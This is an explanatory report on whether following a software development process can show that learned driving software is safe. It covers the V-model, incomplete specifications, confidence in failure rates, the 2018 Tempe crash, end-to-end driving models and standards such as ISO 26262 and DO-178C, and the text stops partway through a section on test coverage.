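# Whether a software development process can show that an AI system is safe: the case of driving software

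## The question and the terms it needs

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It controls aircraft, shuts down nuclear reactors, sets radiotherapy doses and, in a growing number of cities, drives driverless taxis. Engineers and regulators have long trusted such software partly because of the process used to build it, in which developers write down what the program must do, colleagues review the design, and the company tests the program and keeps records. This process is harder to apply to driving software because much of it learns its behaviour from data. Nobody writes that behaviour down first, so reviewers and testers have no complete specification to check it against.

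If a developer has followed a good process, how far can anyone else conclude that the car is safe? A regulator has to decide whether to approve it and a passenger whether to get in, while a pedestrian shares the road with it either way.

Regulators ask for more than a good process. In June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, manufacturers must keep audited safety processes running throughout the system's life and provide evidence that it "poses no unreasonable risk". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the rules, which also includes a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use),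 monitoring once the cars are in service, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The rules therefore treat the process as relevant to safety, but leave open how much it could show by itself.

One reason to examine the development process, and not only the car, is that software is pure design, as *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) points out. Tyres wear out, and engineers have good statistics on how often they do, but a program has no parts that wear. It fails because a person made a mistake in designing it, so it seems natural to ask how carefully the people worked. However, Littlewood expected development methods to remain weak grounds for claiming reliability, even if good evidence for the methods turned up, and in 1996 he saw no such evidence.

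### Specification, verification, validation

A specification states what a system must and must not do in each situation it may meet, precisely enough that the system can be checked against it. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the system and the specification serve the real need, which here is safe driving.

Suppose the specification for a thermostat in a baby's bedroom requires the heating to turn on below 26 °C and off above 27 °C. An engineer tests the thermostat and finds that it switches at exactly those temperatures. The thermostat has passed verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, but it keeps the room far too hot for a baby. More tests of the same kind won't help, because the thermostat already does what the specification requires. Someone has to check whether 26 °C was a sensible choice, which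 is part of validation.

The same mistake can be less obvious in cars. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use an automatic emergency brake as their running example. The brake exists to prevent accidents that the driver can no longer avoid, but braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. If the specification covers when to brake but not when to refrain from braking, the system could pass verification and still cause rear-end collisions. Rueß and Burton describe a proposal to judge systems by correctness (the system does what it is supposed to do under foreseeable conditions), intent (someone has properly captured what it is supposed to do) and acceptability (it causes no unacceptable harm). In this report's terms, verification addresses correctness, while validation addresses intent and acceptability.

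A component that learns from data can still be verified if someone has written a requirement that others can test it against. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) prescribes at least one verification activity for every safety requirement on a learned model, using data that the development team has not seen. Unseen data matters because a model can do well on the examples it was trained on and badly on new ones. But this testing does not cover requirements that nobody knew how to write.

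### Process assurance and product evidence

Process assurance is confidence drawn from how people developed a system. Product evidence is confidence drawn from tests, proofs and operating records of the finished system. For the thermostat, records showing that two engineers reviewed the circuit diagram and that the factory calibrated its instruments in March provide process assurance. A winter of temperature readings from the bedroom provides product evidence. A thermostat can be faulty despite immaculate development records, or work for thirty years even though an amateur soldered it together over a weekend.

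Tests can provide evidence about both the development process and the product, which causes some confusion. If a developer plans and runs 400 tests, that work is part of the process, but the system's behavior in those tests is a fact about the product, even if the developer keeps terrible records.

Rueß and Burton summarize traditional, prescriptive safety standards in one sentence: "If you do ... then the system will be safe." The dispute is over whether doing what a standard prescribes justifies the conclusion that the system will be safe.

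### The V-model

The best-known picture of a disciplined process is the V-model. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) notes that it has served as a reference for system development for decades. Work moves down the left arm of the V from a general statement of need to detailed design, and reaches the code at the bottom. It then moves up the right arm through tests of larger and larger assemblies. The criteria for passing each test come from the document at the same level on the left arm.

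Here is the V for a conventional, hand-written emergency brake, with invented numbers:

| Left arm: what engineers write | Example | Right arm: the matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle requirements | The car stops for a pedestrian who steps into its lane | Drive the whole car at a dummy on a test track |
| Software requirements | The software commands braking within 0.2 seconds of receiving a valid collision warning | Run the complete software on the car's own computer and time it |
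| Architecture: the parts and what they exchange | The tracker sends distance in metres and speed in metres per second | Join the parts and check that the values arrive in the right units |
| Unit design: what each part computes | Time to collision is distance divided by closing speed | Feed one part 20 metres and 10 metres per second; expect 2 seconds |

Developers work down the left column, write the code, and then work up the right column. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic and software faults in road vehicles, calls for evidence at similar levels. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists software safety requirements, verification of individual units, verification of the integrated software, and tests of the software embedded in its hardware.

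The V breaks an unmanageable question into small ones. The tester who feeds in 20 metres and 10 metres per second doesn't need an opinion about good driving. When a test fails, its level on the V suggests where to look for the mistake. But all the other documents and their matching tests depend on the vehicle requirements at the top left. If those requirements contain an error, the documents and tests repeat it and every test passes, as in the overheated bedroom example.

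A learned component does not fit well in the lower rows. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no counterpart to "distance divided by closing speed" because it reproduces a relation between inputs and outputs learned from examples. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that the V-model suits such systems only to a limited extent, and they describe what two companies do instead. Tesla trains a network, runs it silently in customers' cars, uses more than 200 automatic triggers to catch likely errors, and retrains the network on the results. Moving from silent running to actual driving needs a safety argument, but Ullrich and colleagues write that Tesla gives no further information about this. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, works in repeated rounds that Ullrich and colleagues liken to two Vs in succession, one for the process and one for the product.

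### What is inside an automated driving system

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged. This definition follows the international standard quoted in Hogan Lovells' *The Road to Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). It excludes systems that steer and brake while a human driver watches and remains responsible, however capable they are.

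The classical design is a chain of steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw signals, and a localisation step works out where the car is. Perception turns the signals into a description of the surroundings, which might include a pedestrian on the kerb 30 metres ahead, walking towards the road. Prediction estimates where she will be over the next several seconds. Planning uses that estimate to choose a path and speed for the car, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. The steps repeat as the car moves and the sensors produce new signals.

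Perception was the obvious place to use learned components, because nobody has managed to write rules for what a pedestrian looks like in all clothing and lighting. In 2022, Rueß and Burton could still describe planning as usually done by more traditional software, though sometimes by a learned component. In Salako and Muhammad's typical example from 2026, the main channel is based on machine learning and runs from the sensors through perception and prediction to candidate paths. A runtime monitor, which is a separate and simpler component, checks the main system's outputs during operation and can override them.

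End-to-end designs go further, using one network to turn sensor data into a driving path, or even directly into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, date Tesla's switch to 2024, when version 12 of its driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Training typically starts with imitation, in which the network learns to predict what human drivers did. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the network for outcomes such as wider safety margins, often in simulated situations too rare or dangerous to collect on the road. Nebot and Berrio Perez are enthusiastic about the results but concede that the design of the rewards and the realism of the simulation can limit how far the improvements carry over to real roads.

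For someone checking the system, the important difference is whether it has interfaces between its components. In a classical design, an engineer can write and test a requirement at each interface, such as detecting pedestrians at 30 metres under stated lighting. Errors can still pass from one component to the next, so a flawless planner will drive into a pedestrian whom perception missed. A pure end-to-end design has no interfaces at which to set such requirements.

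In practice, few designs are that pure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the term "end-to-end" as overloaded, and many systems with that label keep considerable internal structure. *Modular end-to-end* designs, which *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (2026) covers, retain recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning but train them together towards one objective. Other networks learn side tasks such as detecting objects or estimating depth, as *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes. An engineer can inspect the output of a side task, but an accurate box around a pedestrian does not guarantee that the network's steering depends on that box.

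### Operating domain and open context

Developers claim only that an ADS can drive within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is meant for (the standards call this the "operational design domain"). Waymo's service in Austin, for instance, began inside a fixed area that the company widened as results came in.

A safety figure means little without its domain, the conditions it covers. Littlewood warned against talking of "the" reliability of a program, because reliability depends on how the program is used, and we cannot infer from its failures in one environment how it will perform in another. Driving software's record on wide, dry streets is therefore poor evidence of how safely it will drive on narrow, snowy ones.

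Even a narrow operating domain leaves an open context, which is an environment whose possible situations cannot all be listed in advance. "Daytime, no snow, central Austin, below 40 miles per hour" rules out a blizzard but not a mattress sliding off a lorry or a child in a cardboard robot costume. Rueß and Burton recall a fatal crash in which a car with its automation switched on met a white truck against a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle also contributed. Each of these conditions is ordinary, but the combination is very rare. Developers respond by collecting huge numbers of driving scenarios, but Rueß and Burton object that nobody knows how to tell when the collection is large enough.

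### A failure rate and confidence in it

The claim "we are 95% sure that this car causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles" contains two numbers, and people often use the word "confidence" for both. One fatal crash per 100 million miles is a failure rate, which describes the car, while the 95% describes how good the grounds are of the people making the claim. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) separates uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in the assessment. Someone can be certain that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six and still not know what the next throw will bring. With a car, both the failure rate and what will happen in the next mile are uncertain.

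*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% can mean two things. In classical statistics, it means that if the true rate were worse than the claimed bound, a test this long would have had at most a 5% chance of passing without a failure. In Bayesian statistics, it is the assessor's probability that the rate is below the bound, given what they believed beforehand and what the test then showed. Process assurance can inform that prior belief. For example, an assessor might start out 80% confident in some bound and then revise that figure as the test miles come in. The 80% is a guess unless it is based on a record of similar practices giving good results in similar projects.

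The same evidence can give more confidence in a modest claim than in a bold one. The software-driven system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally required to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Doubts about the quality of the software's development process led to a weaker claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, which a new analysis of the whole plant found sufficient. More generally, a study of computers in the British nuclear industry recommended that regulators, who already wanted claimed failure rates to be as low as reasonably practicable, should also want confidence in those claims to be as high as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues report that nobody had adopted the recommendation by 2007.

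Low confidence in an estimated failure rate can make the expected rate much higher than the best guess. Bloomfield and colleagues model an assessor whose best guess is that a safety function fails 3 times in 1,000 demands, but who is only about 67% sure that the true rate is below 10 in 1,000. The true rate cannot be much lower than the best guess, because it cannot go below zero, but it could be much higher. Averaged over all the rates the assessor considers possible, the expected rate is therefore 10 in 1,000, more than three times the best guess.

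They also show that if an assessor is 1 − *x* confident that the probability of failure is below *y*, and says nothing else, the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as *x* + *y* − *xy*. If each mile counts as a demand, the driving claim has *x* = 0.05 and *y* = 0.00000001, which gives a worst case of just over 0.05, or about one fatal crash every twenty miles. Nobody believes that of a car on the road today, but ruling it out takes other evidence, because being 95% sure of the claim sets no limit on how likely failure is if the claim is wrong.

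The claim that a program never fails is the one exception to the rule that bolder claims need more support. Littlewood wrote that he might accept an argument for that claim and still reject a claim that the program fails once in a billion hours. The claim of perfection can rest on logic if the program is so simple that a person can understand all of it and find no mistake. Someone who claims one failure in a billion hours accepts that the program may contain mistakes but asserts that they almost never cause a failure, which is much harder to know.

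## Why learned driving behaviour has no complete specification

The main reason for doubting that the usual development process is enough for software that learned to drive from examples is a short argument about specifications:

1. Verification compares a system's behaviour with its specification.
2. Nobody has a complete specification for a component that learned its behaviour from data.
3. Therefore nobody can completely verify such a component.

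The conclusion follows from the premises. Most critics accept it, but reply that learning is not the cause of the problem or that safety doesn't require complete verification. Rueß and Burton write that current certification regimes require correct and complete specifications before a system goes into operation, so the conclusion matters in practice. They doubt that ISO 26262 or the aviation standard DO-178C can readily apply to AI systems.

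### What complete verification would take

Verification of a software component is complete when someone has shown that, for every input the component may receive, its output meets the requirement. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) expresses this ideal as a contract in which the output must meet stated guarantees whenever the input meets stated assumptions about the operating domain and the rest of the car. A guarantee might be that the component locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres.

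The hand-written calculation of time to collision, from the bottom row of the V-model, comes close to the ideal. *X* is every pair of a distance up to 200 metres and a closing speed between 0.1 and 70 metres per second. *R* is the requirement that the output equal the distance divided by the speed, within rounding error. *f* is one line of code that performs the division. Engineers cannot test every pair, but they don't need to, because they can see from the code that it treats 21 metres the same way as 20.

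Now let *f* be a neural network that receives a camera image and reports whether it shows a pedestrian. Nobody can list *X*, the set of images it might receive. Even a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 10^24,000 possible versions. The division also has more inputs than anyone could test, but a single sentence describes them all, whereas nobody can describe exactly which images a street camera might one day produce.

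*R* is missing too, because "pedestrian" refers to something in the world and the network receives only pixel values. Burton and Herd call a pedestrian an emergent phenomenon relative to an image, since the concept exists at a different level from the pixels. They also describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they have written down. The gap matters more when the system takes over decisions from a human driver, who would have understood the situation without written instructions.

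An engineer can print every number in the network and still not understand how *f* works. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes models with up to trillions of interacting parameters, whose outputs can change significantly when the input changes slightly. A correct answer on one image therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a nearly identical one, so the shortcut that worked for the division doesn't work here. Researchers can sometimes prove that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer, but such a robustness proof doesn't show that the original answer was right.

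These difficulties make one another worse. If engineers had *R* in a form a computer could evaluate, they could generate millions of images and check the answers automatically. If they could read *f*, a few well-chosen tests would cover large parts of *X*. Without either option, they have to collect images, ask people what each one shows, and hope the rest of *X* is similar.

### Trying to specify a pedestrian

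An engineer who tries to write *R* anyway might first define pedestrians by what they are, requiring the network to report a pedestrian whenever a person on foot is within 50 metres and visible to the camera. She might then define them by appearance, as upright figures between 0.8 and 2.1 metres tall with a head, two arms and two legs.

A person walking in an inflatable dinosaur costume is a pedestrian, so the network should report her. A description based on how pedestrians look would exclude her, because she has a tail and the costume hides her head. The engineer could loosen the description to allow for costumes, but then it might also fit an inflatable dinosaur tied down outside a car dealership.

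Another case is a man pushing a pushchair that hides his legs. A definition of pedestrians by appearance must then state how much of a body has to be visible. Defining them as people on foot doesn't settle the case either, because the baby is not on foot. If the network detects only the man, the planner may treat the obstacle as ending at his hands, although the baby is a metre further into the road.

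Then a bus drives past, its side showing a life-size photograph of a runner. The photograph fits the description by appearance, so the car may brake hard for it. The engineer adds an exception for flat figures on the sides of vehicles. She then needs an exception to that exception, for a real runner standing in front of the bus.

Defining pedestrians by what they are gives better answers, but only because the reader can already recognise a person. A test program can't tell from pixels whether something is "a human being on foot" unless it already contains a reliable pedestrian detector, which is what the engineer is trying to build. In practice, *R* is therefore largely the judgement of the people who label the images.

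She might avoid the word "pedestrian" and require the car not to hit anything. But the car also has to anticipate what will happen next. A pedestrian waiting on the kerb takes up about as much space as a post, but only the pedestrian might step into the road. A system that can't tell them apart has to slow down for every post or drive as if every pedestrian will stay put.

### Training data as a partial specification

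People who can't define a pedestrian can still point to one, so developers can train a system on images that people have labelled. Each image labelled "pedestrian" amounts to a small requirement that the system give that output for that image. In this sense, Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, describe the requirements and high-level design of autonomous vehicles as "implicit in training data".

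Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose making this specification explicit. They treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. In their example, fine days make up 40% of the environment, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%. During the day, the network must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because pedestrians are common then and take priority. At night, it must recognise 85% of each.

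These figures are an example, but they form a specification, since a network can fail to meet them. But they don't specify which pedestrians the network must recognise. If 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the daytime test data use wheelchairs, a network that misses all 50 of them and 40 other people still passes, with 91%. The engineers could set separate targets for wheelchair users and people on crutches, but they can't do this for groups they haven't thought of. Kuwajima and colleagues point to the CV-HAZOP catalogue, which lists 1,469 risks for computer vision. Testing just the pairs of these risks would mean covering more than a million combinations.

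The data also leave out the reason for each label. If every pedestrian in the training images is near a crossing, the labels fit the rules "people are pedestrians" and "upright shapes near white stripes are pedestrians" equally well, and nothing in the data determines which rule the network will learn. The labels also don't indicate that overlooking a child is worse than mistaking a bin for a child, so developers have to add that separately. Some labels are wrong too, and Burton and Herd warn that manual labelling may have a high error rate.

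Testing a network on images it has not seen before won't necessarily reveal what its training data lacks. Kuwajima and colleagues explain that developers usually gather one pool of data and split it into training and test sets. If the pool has no images of wheelchairs, neither set does, and the network can still do very well on the test. Developers don't know how closely the pool resembles what the car will meet on the road, and the resemblance can fade after release as traffic changes.

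### The Tempe crash

Sometimes an engineer could easily have written the missing requirement. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. According to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019), the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

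The system predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. It assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal, but if the system had kept classifying the woman as a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions and started again.

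The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's records:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
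| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

With 1.2 seconds left, the car could have avoided her only by braking or steering harder than its design allowed. The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced for fear that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation it was designed to warn the human operator and slow down gradually, not brake fully. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact.

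The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Jaywalking was a realistic possibility on that stretch of road. The city later counted 66 pedestrians there in 24 hours, although a nearby event probably raised the number, and a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Checking its emergency response against its design would have revealed no fault, because it responded as designed.

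The crash is mixed evidence for the missing-specification argument. The changing labels show how difficult it can be to recognise a woman with a bicycle. But the rules about goals and past positions can each be stated in a sentence, and after the crash Uber changed the system so that it kept an object's past positions when the class changed. Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It told the NTSB that the new version classified the woman correctly from about 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. However, this was Uber's own simulation, and its engineers had had months to study the crash.

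Other things besides a better specification could also have saved the pedestrian. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but it was inactive while Uber's system drove.

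### Koopman's claim and the open context

At a US Department of Transportation workshop in March 2024, Koopman claimed on a slide that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", meaning the V-model. Nolte and colleagues explain the reasoning in Bayesian terms. A rigorous process gives engineers strong reason to believe that a system is safe before they test it, and the tests then confirm or refute that belief. If training replaces rigorous design, engineers have to rely much more on the tests.

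Nolte and colleagues reply that machine learning is not the only reason the V-model fails. They regard the open context as the root cause of difficulties that affect automated driving however developers build the system. In their hypothetical example, a car drives past a row of parked vehicles just as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them, and it is going too fast to stop. Its developers never included hidden areas in their description of the world, so nothing required the car to slow down near them. A team that wrote the software entirely by hand could have made the same omission.

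Once the developers notice the problem of hidden road users, they can require the car to respond to them. They can also require the training data for any learned parts of the system to contain labelled hidden areas.

In this reply, Nolte and colleagues concede that three difficulties are specific to AI: its inner workings can't be read, it is sensitive to small changes in the input, and developers have to show that a dataset is good enough. They also point out that ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles, assumes that requirements for the whole system already exist, and that connecting these to the performance of a learned part needs further work. In their own example, requiring labelled hidden areas in the data controls what goes into training, but it doesn't determine how the car will behave when it next passes a row of parked vans.

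Either cause can leave a specification incomplete without the other. In a fenced warehouse with twenty workers in identical orange overalls, the context is nearly closed, but engineers still can't write a rule that identifies a worker from pixels, or read the network that does. A car on a public road could have perfect perception and a planner made entirely of hand-written rules. Anyone could read those rules, but they may not cover a mattress sliding off a lorry. Nolte and colleagues are therefore right that getting rid of neural networks would not make the road predictable, but the road's unpredictability does not fully explain why a network is hard to check.

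Koopman's other work is closer to their position than the slogan suggests. The abstract of the paper that goes with the slides, also called *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), identifies five areas in which autonomous vehicles strain the V-model, including complex requirements, the absence of a driver and learning from examples. He also co-authored Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues' *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (2024), a seminar report that says it is widely accepted that machine learning disrupts safety engineering. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), however, still uses the V-model and works out what each phase would involve for a learned component.

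### Incomplete and partial specifications

Some engineers object that conventional software never had complete requirements either, so learned software is no worse off. This objection is supported by the Tempe crash, the overheated bedroom, and the emergency brake with no rule about when not to brake. Conventional programs can also be hard to check even when their requirements are good. Rueß and Burton mention a 2011 NASA study of software that controlled a car's acceleration. The researchers found that different parts of the program might read the sensors at conflicting moments. They judged the software "untestable" and could not rule out unsafe control actions.

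Anyone who raises this objection accepts that complete verification is out of reach, and the objection is a reason to trust conventional software less. It also leaves out a difference in how engineers repair the two kinds of software. Uber's engineers could find the rule that discarded past positions and change it. If a network misses wheelchair users, its developers have to add images of wheelchairs and retrain it. They then have to check that it still recognises everyone else, because retraining may change parameters that many other answers depend on.

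A more promising objection is that safety needs only a partial specification. For the emergency brake, Rueß and Burton propose identifying a set *S* of safe states, which might include every state in which the car can still stop before it reaches the vehicle ahead. Engineers then verify that emergency braking from a state in *S* always leaves the car in *S*. They don't have to specify good driving in general. If the learned part outputs an unsafe action, a runtime monitor can hand control to a simpler, conventionally built controller. Formal driving rules, such as minimum following distances, are similar partial specifications.

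But this leaves the rest of the car's behaviour unspecified, and the monitor depends on accurate information. *S* describes positions and speeds in the world, which the car has to work out through perception. If a network misclassifies a real runner as a poster, and the monitor relies on that network, it will receive a description of an empty road and approve the car's speed. Rueß and Burton think that such methods suit only a rather small class of systems, namely conventional automation with some learned capabilities added.

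Burton and Herd relax the ideal in another way. Because a realistic network will always make some errors, they replace "every input" with an acceptable failure rate that weights each input by how often it occurs in the operating domain. This removes the need to check every image in *X*, but it requires knowing how often each kind of input occurs. Burton and Herd concede that nobody can know this perfectly for driving.

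Getting the frequencies wrong can greatly change the measured miss rate. A network might miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 20 at night. If 95% of the pedestrians in the test images appear by day, it misses about 1 in 290. In a taxi that encounters half its pedestrians at night, the same network misses about 1 in 39. People still have to decide which images contain pedestrians before anyone can count the misses.

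All these objections concern verification. They don't rule out evidence that requires no specification of the component, such as a comparison of the crash records of driverless cars and human drivers. People can establish that a car hit a pedestrian without defining "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

### End-to-end and vision-language models

In the examples so far, some part of the car has the job of recognising pedestrians. An end-to-end design may have no such part.

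An interface between perception and planning makes a driving system much easier to check. Suppose engineers want to cover 50 kinds of pedestrian, 20 kinds of lighting and 30 traffic situations. With an interface, they can test perception on the 1,000 combinations of pedestrian and lighting, and planning on the 30 traffic situations, for a total of 1,030 tests. Testing the two separately assumes that perception gives the planner a correct description, but engineers can at least write that assumption down and test it. Without an interface, a kind of lighting might make the car behave wrongly in only one traffic situation, so engineers have to consider all 30,000 combinations.

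*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues against such interfaces. Developers may tune perception to score well at detecting objects, which is only weakly related to good planning, and the description that perception passes on omits information from the sensors. In Tempe, the system similarly discarded the woman's past movements each time it changed her label. A network trained on the whole task might have used them. But the NTSB could reconstruct the crash second by second because the system recorded its labels and predicted paths. With a pure end-to-end network, investigators would have the images, the steering commands, and many intermediate numbers with no agreed meaning.

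According to the survey, when end-to-end systems keep internal structure, training shapes it to serve the final driving plan. UniAD, for example, organises detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around planning. World4Drive plans from an internal representation of the world that it learns without human labels for the objects in view. An engineer who wants to require World4Drive to detect pedestrians at 30 metres may find no output to which the requirement applies.

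Vision-language-action models connect camera images and language to driving actions, and some use reasoning in words to support their choice of action. If a model writes that it is slowing down for a man with a pushchair, an engineer can check whether the man is there, but it is harder to establish whether that reasoning affected the braking. The survey lists the link between language and action as an open problem. It adds that earlier surveys paid less attention to whether language improves the driving itself or only the model's answers and explanations. If the model accepts spoken instructions, *X* must also include anything a passenger might say.

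An end-to-end model needs an *R* for driving as a whole, and researchers often use a human driver as the standard. They measure how far the model's planned path is from the path a person took in a recording. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but according to the survey, it often fails to measure whether the car avoids collisions, obeys the rules or recovers from its own mistakes. If the driver in the recording passed a fallen branch on the left, a model that passes it safely on the right gets a poor score, while a model that follows the driver's path 40 centimetres too far to the right may get a good score and hit the branch.

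Recordings of competent driving also contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. A model that departs slightly from what the human drivers did may reach situations that are rare in its training data. It is likely to make further errors there, and may eventually leave the route or crash. ChauffeurNet's developers knew that examples of recovery were missing, so they were able to add some by introducing artificial disturbances into the training data.

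Engineers can still write requirements for the car as a whole. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which includes a case study of end-to-end driving, starts with requirements, followed by a verification and validation phase and a post-deployment phase. In the V-model table, the rows about stopping for a pedestrian and responding within 0.2 seconds still apply whatever is inside the software, but the rows about the tracker's units and the time-to-collision formula no longer apply if no part of the system tracks objects or computes that time. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, does not yet compensate for losing these requirements. According to *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), its use on end-to-end driving against the disturbances that vehicles actually meet remains largely unexplored. Developers of these systems therefore have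 to rely more on testing the whole car.

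## What following a development process shows

A car maker that can't write a complete specification for its pedestrian detector can still follow a process standard. These standards list methods for developing safety-critical software, such as design reviews and particular kinds of test, and companies keep records to show they used them. The most important standards here are ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft. The committees that wrote them had hand-written programs in mind, and even for those programs, engineers disagree about how much the records prove about safety.

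### How the standards grade hazards

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as an emergency brake that fires on a clear motorway. Engineers grade each hazard by how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction matters, how well the driver could control the situation, and how severe the outcome could be (Borg, Englund and colleagues, *Safely Entering the Deep*, 2019). The grade, called an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), runs from A, the lowest, to D. A hazard that falls below A needs only the company's normal quality management.

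If the brake activates at 120 kilometres per hour with a lorry close behind, the driver has about a second to react and the crash could kill. Cars also spend a lot of time on motorways, so the engineers would probably choose one of the higher levels. A seat heater that fails to switch on hurts nobody, so it would fall below level A. In a driverless car, engineers can't justify a lower level by assuming that the driver would cope.

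The level applies to the safety goal ("the car must not brake hard without cause") and to every requirement engineers derive from it, including software requirements. It also determines how strongly the standard recommends each development method. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) count 83 software methods in ISO 26262, ranging from coding guidelines to tests of the finished software.

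Aviation grades software by what its failure would do to the aircraft. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes DO-178B, the standard then in force. It had five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect the aircraft's operation. Higher levels had stricter criteria. DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011 and kept the five levels.

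### From methods to failure rates

These methods are meant to remove mistakes before anyone relies on the software. Salay and Czarnecki sort them by how they do this. Coding guidelines and similar practices prevent faults, verification and testing find faults so that developers can repair them, and fault tolerance stops the remaining faults from causing failures. The principle behind ISO 26262, as they summarise it, is that adequate rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

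Suppose programmers make 100 mistakes, reviewers catch 60 of them, and testers catch 30 of the remaining 40. Ten mistakes are left instead of 100, which is a good reason to require both reviews and tests. But the engineers still can't tell how often the software will fail. One of the ten mistakes might affect every journey, or all ten might be in code that runs once in a million miles. The engineers also don't know that ten are left, because they can count only the mistakes they found. A record of 90 repaired mistakes could result from thorough checking or from careless programming.

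The argument therefore does not connect the methods a company used to the failure rate it achieved. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware failures but prescribes rigour for software, and Salay and Czarnecki note that this approach does not focus on measuring error rates. Two companies could apply every method for ASIL D and produce software with very different failure rates. If both rates were too low for ordinary testing to detect, the companies' records would look much the same.

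Data from hundreds of projects could supply the link, if someone recorded which methods each project used and how often its software later failed. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, writes that some companies can predict defect rates within their own product families, but there is barely any data for the industry as a whole. He notes that US regulators record every fatal road accident, about 40,000 a year, and that researchers have used crash data to show that the stiff, high chassis of pickup trucks endangers people in other vehicles. No government agency has the job of recording fatal accidents caused by software.

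The National Research Council reached the same conclusion. It found that people sometimes claimed extraordinary dependability for the most critical systems on the grounds that the developers had followed a particular process, and called such claims "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". Jackson's article draws heavily on the Council's study, so the two are not independent. But Littlewood had made a similar complaint in 1996, and the data were still missing eleven years later.

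### Evidence that the methods work

Researchers can still compare products that went through different processes. One such comparison concerns a testing requirement known as modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

An emergency brake's code might contain the rule "brake if there is an obstacle ahead, the gap is closing fast, and the driver is not already braking". MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself, and four of the eight possible combinations are enough. The car should brake in the test where all three conditions hold, and should not brake in the three tests where exactly one condition fails. If the programmer typed "or" in place of "and", at least one test would fail. But if the programmer forgot that a steel plate in the road can look like an obstacle on radar, the code would have no condition for steel plates, so MC/DC wouldn't require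 a test with one.

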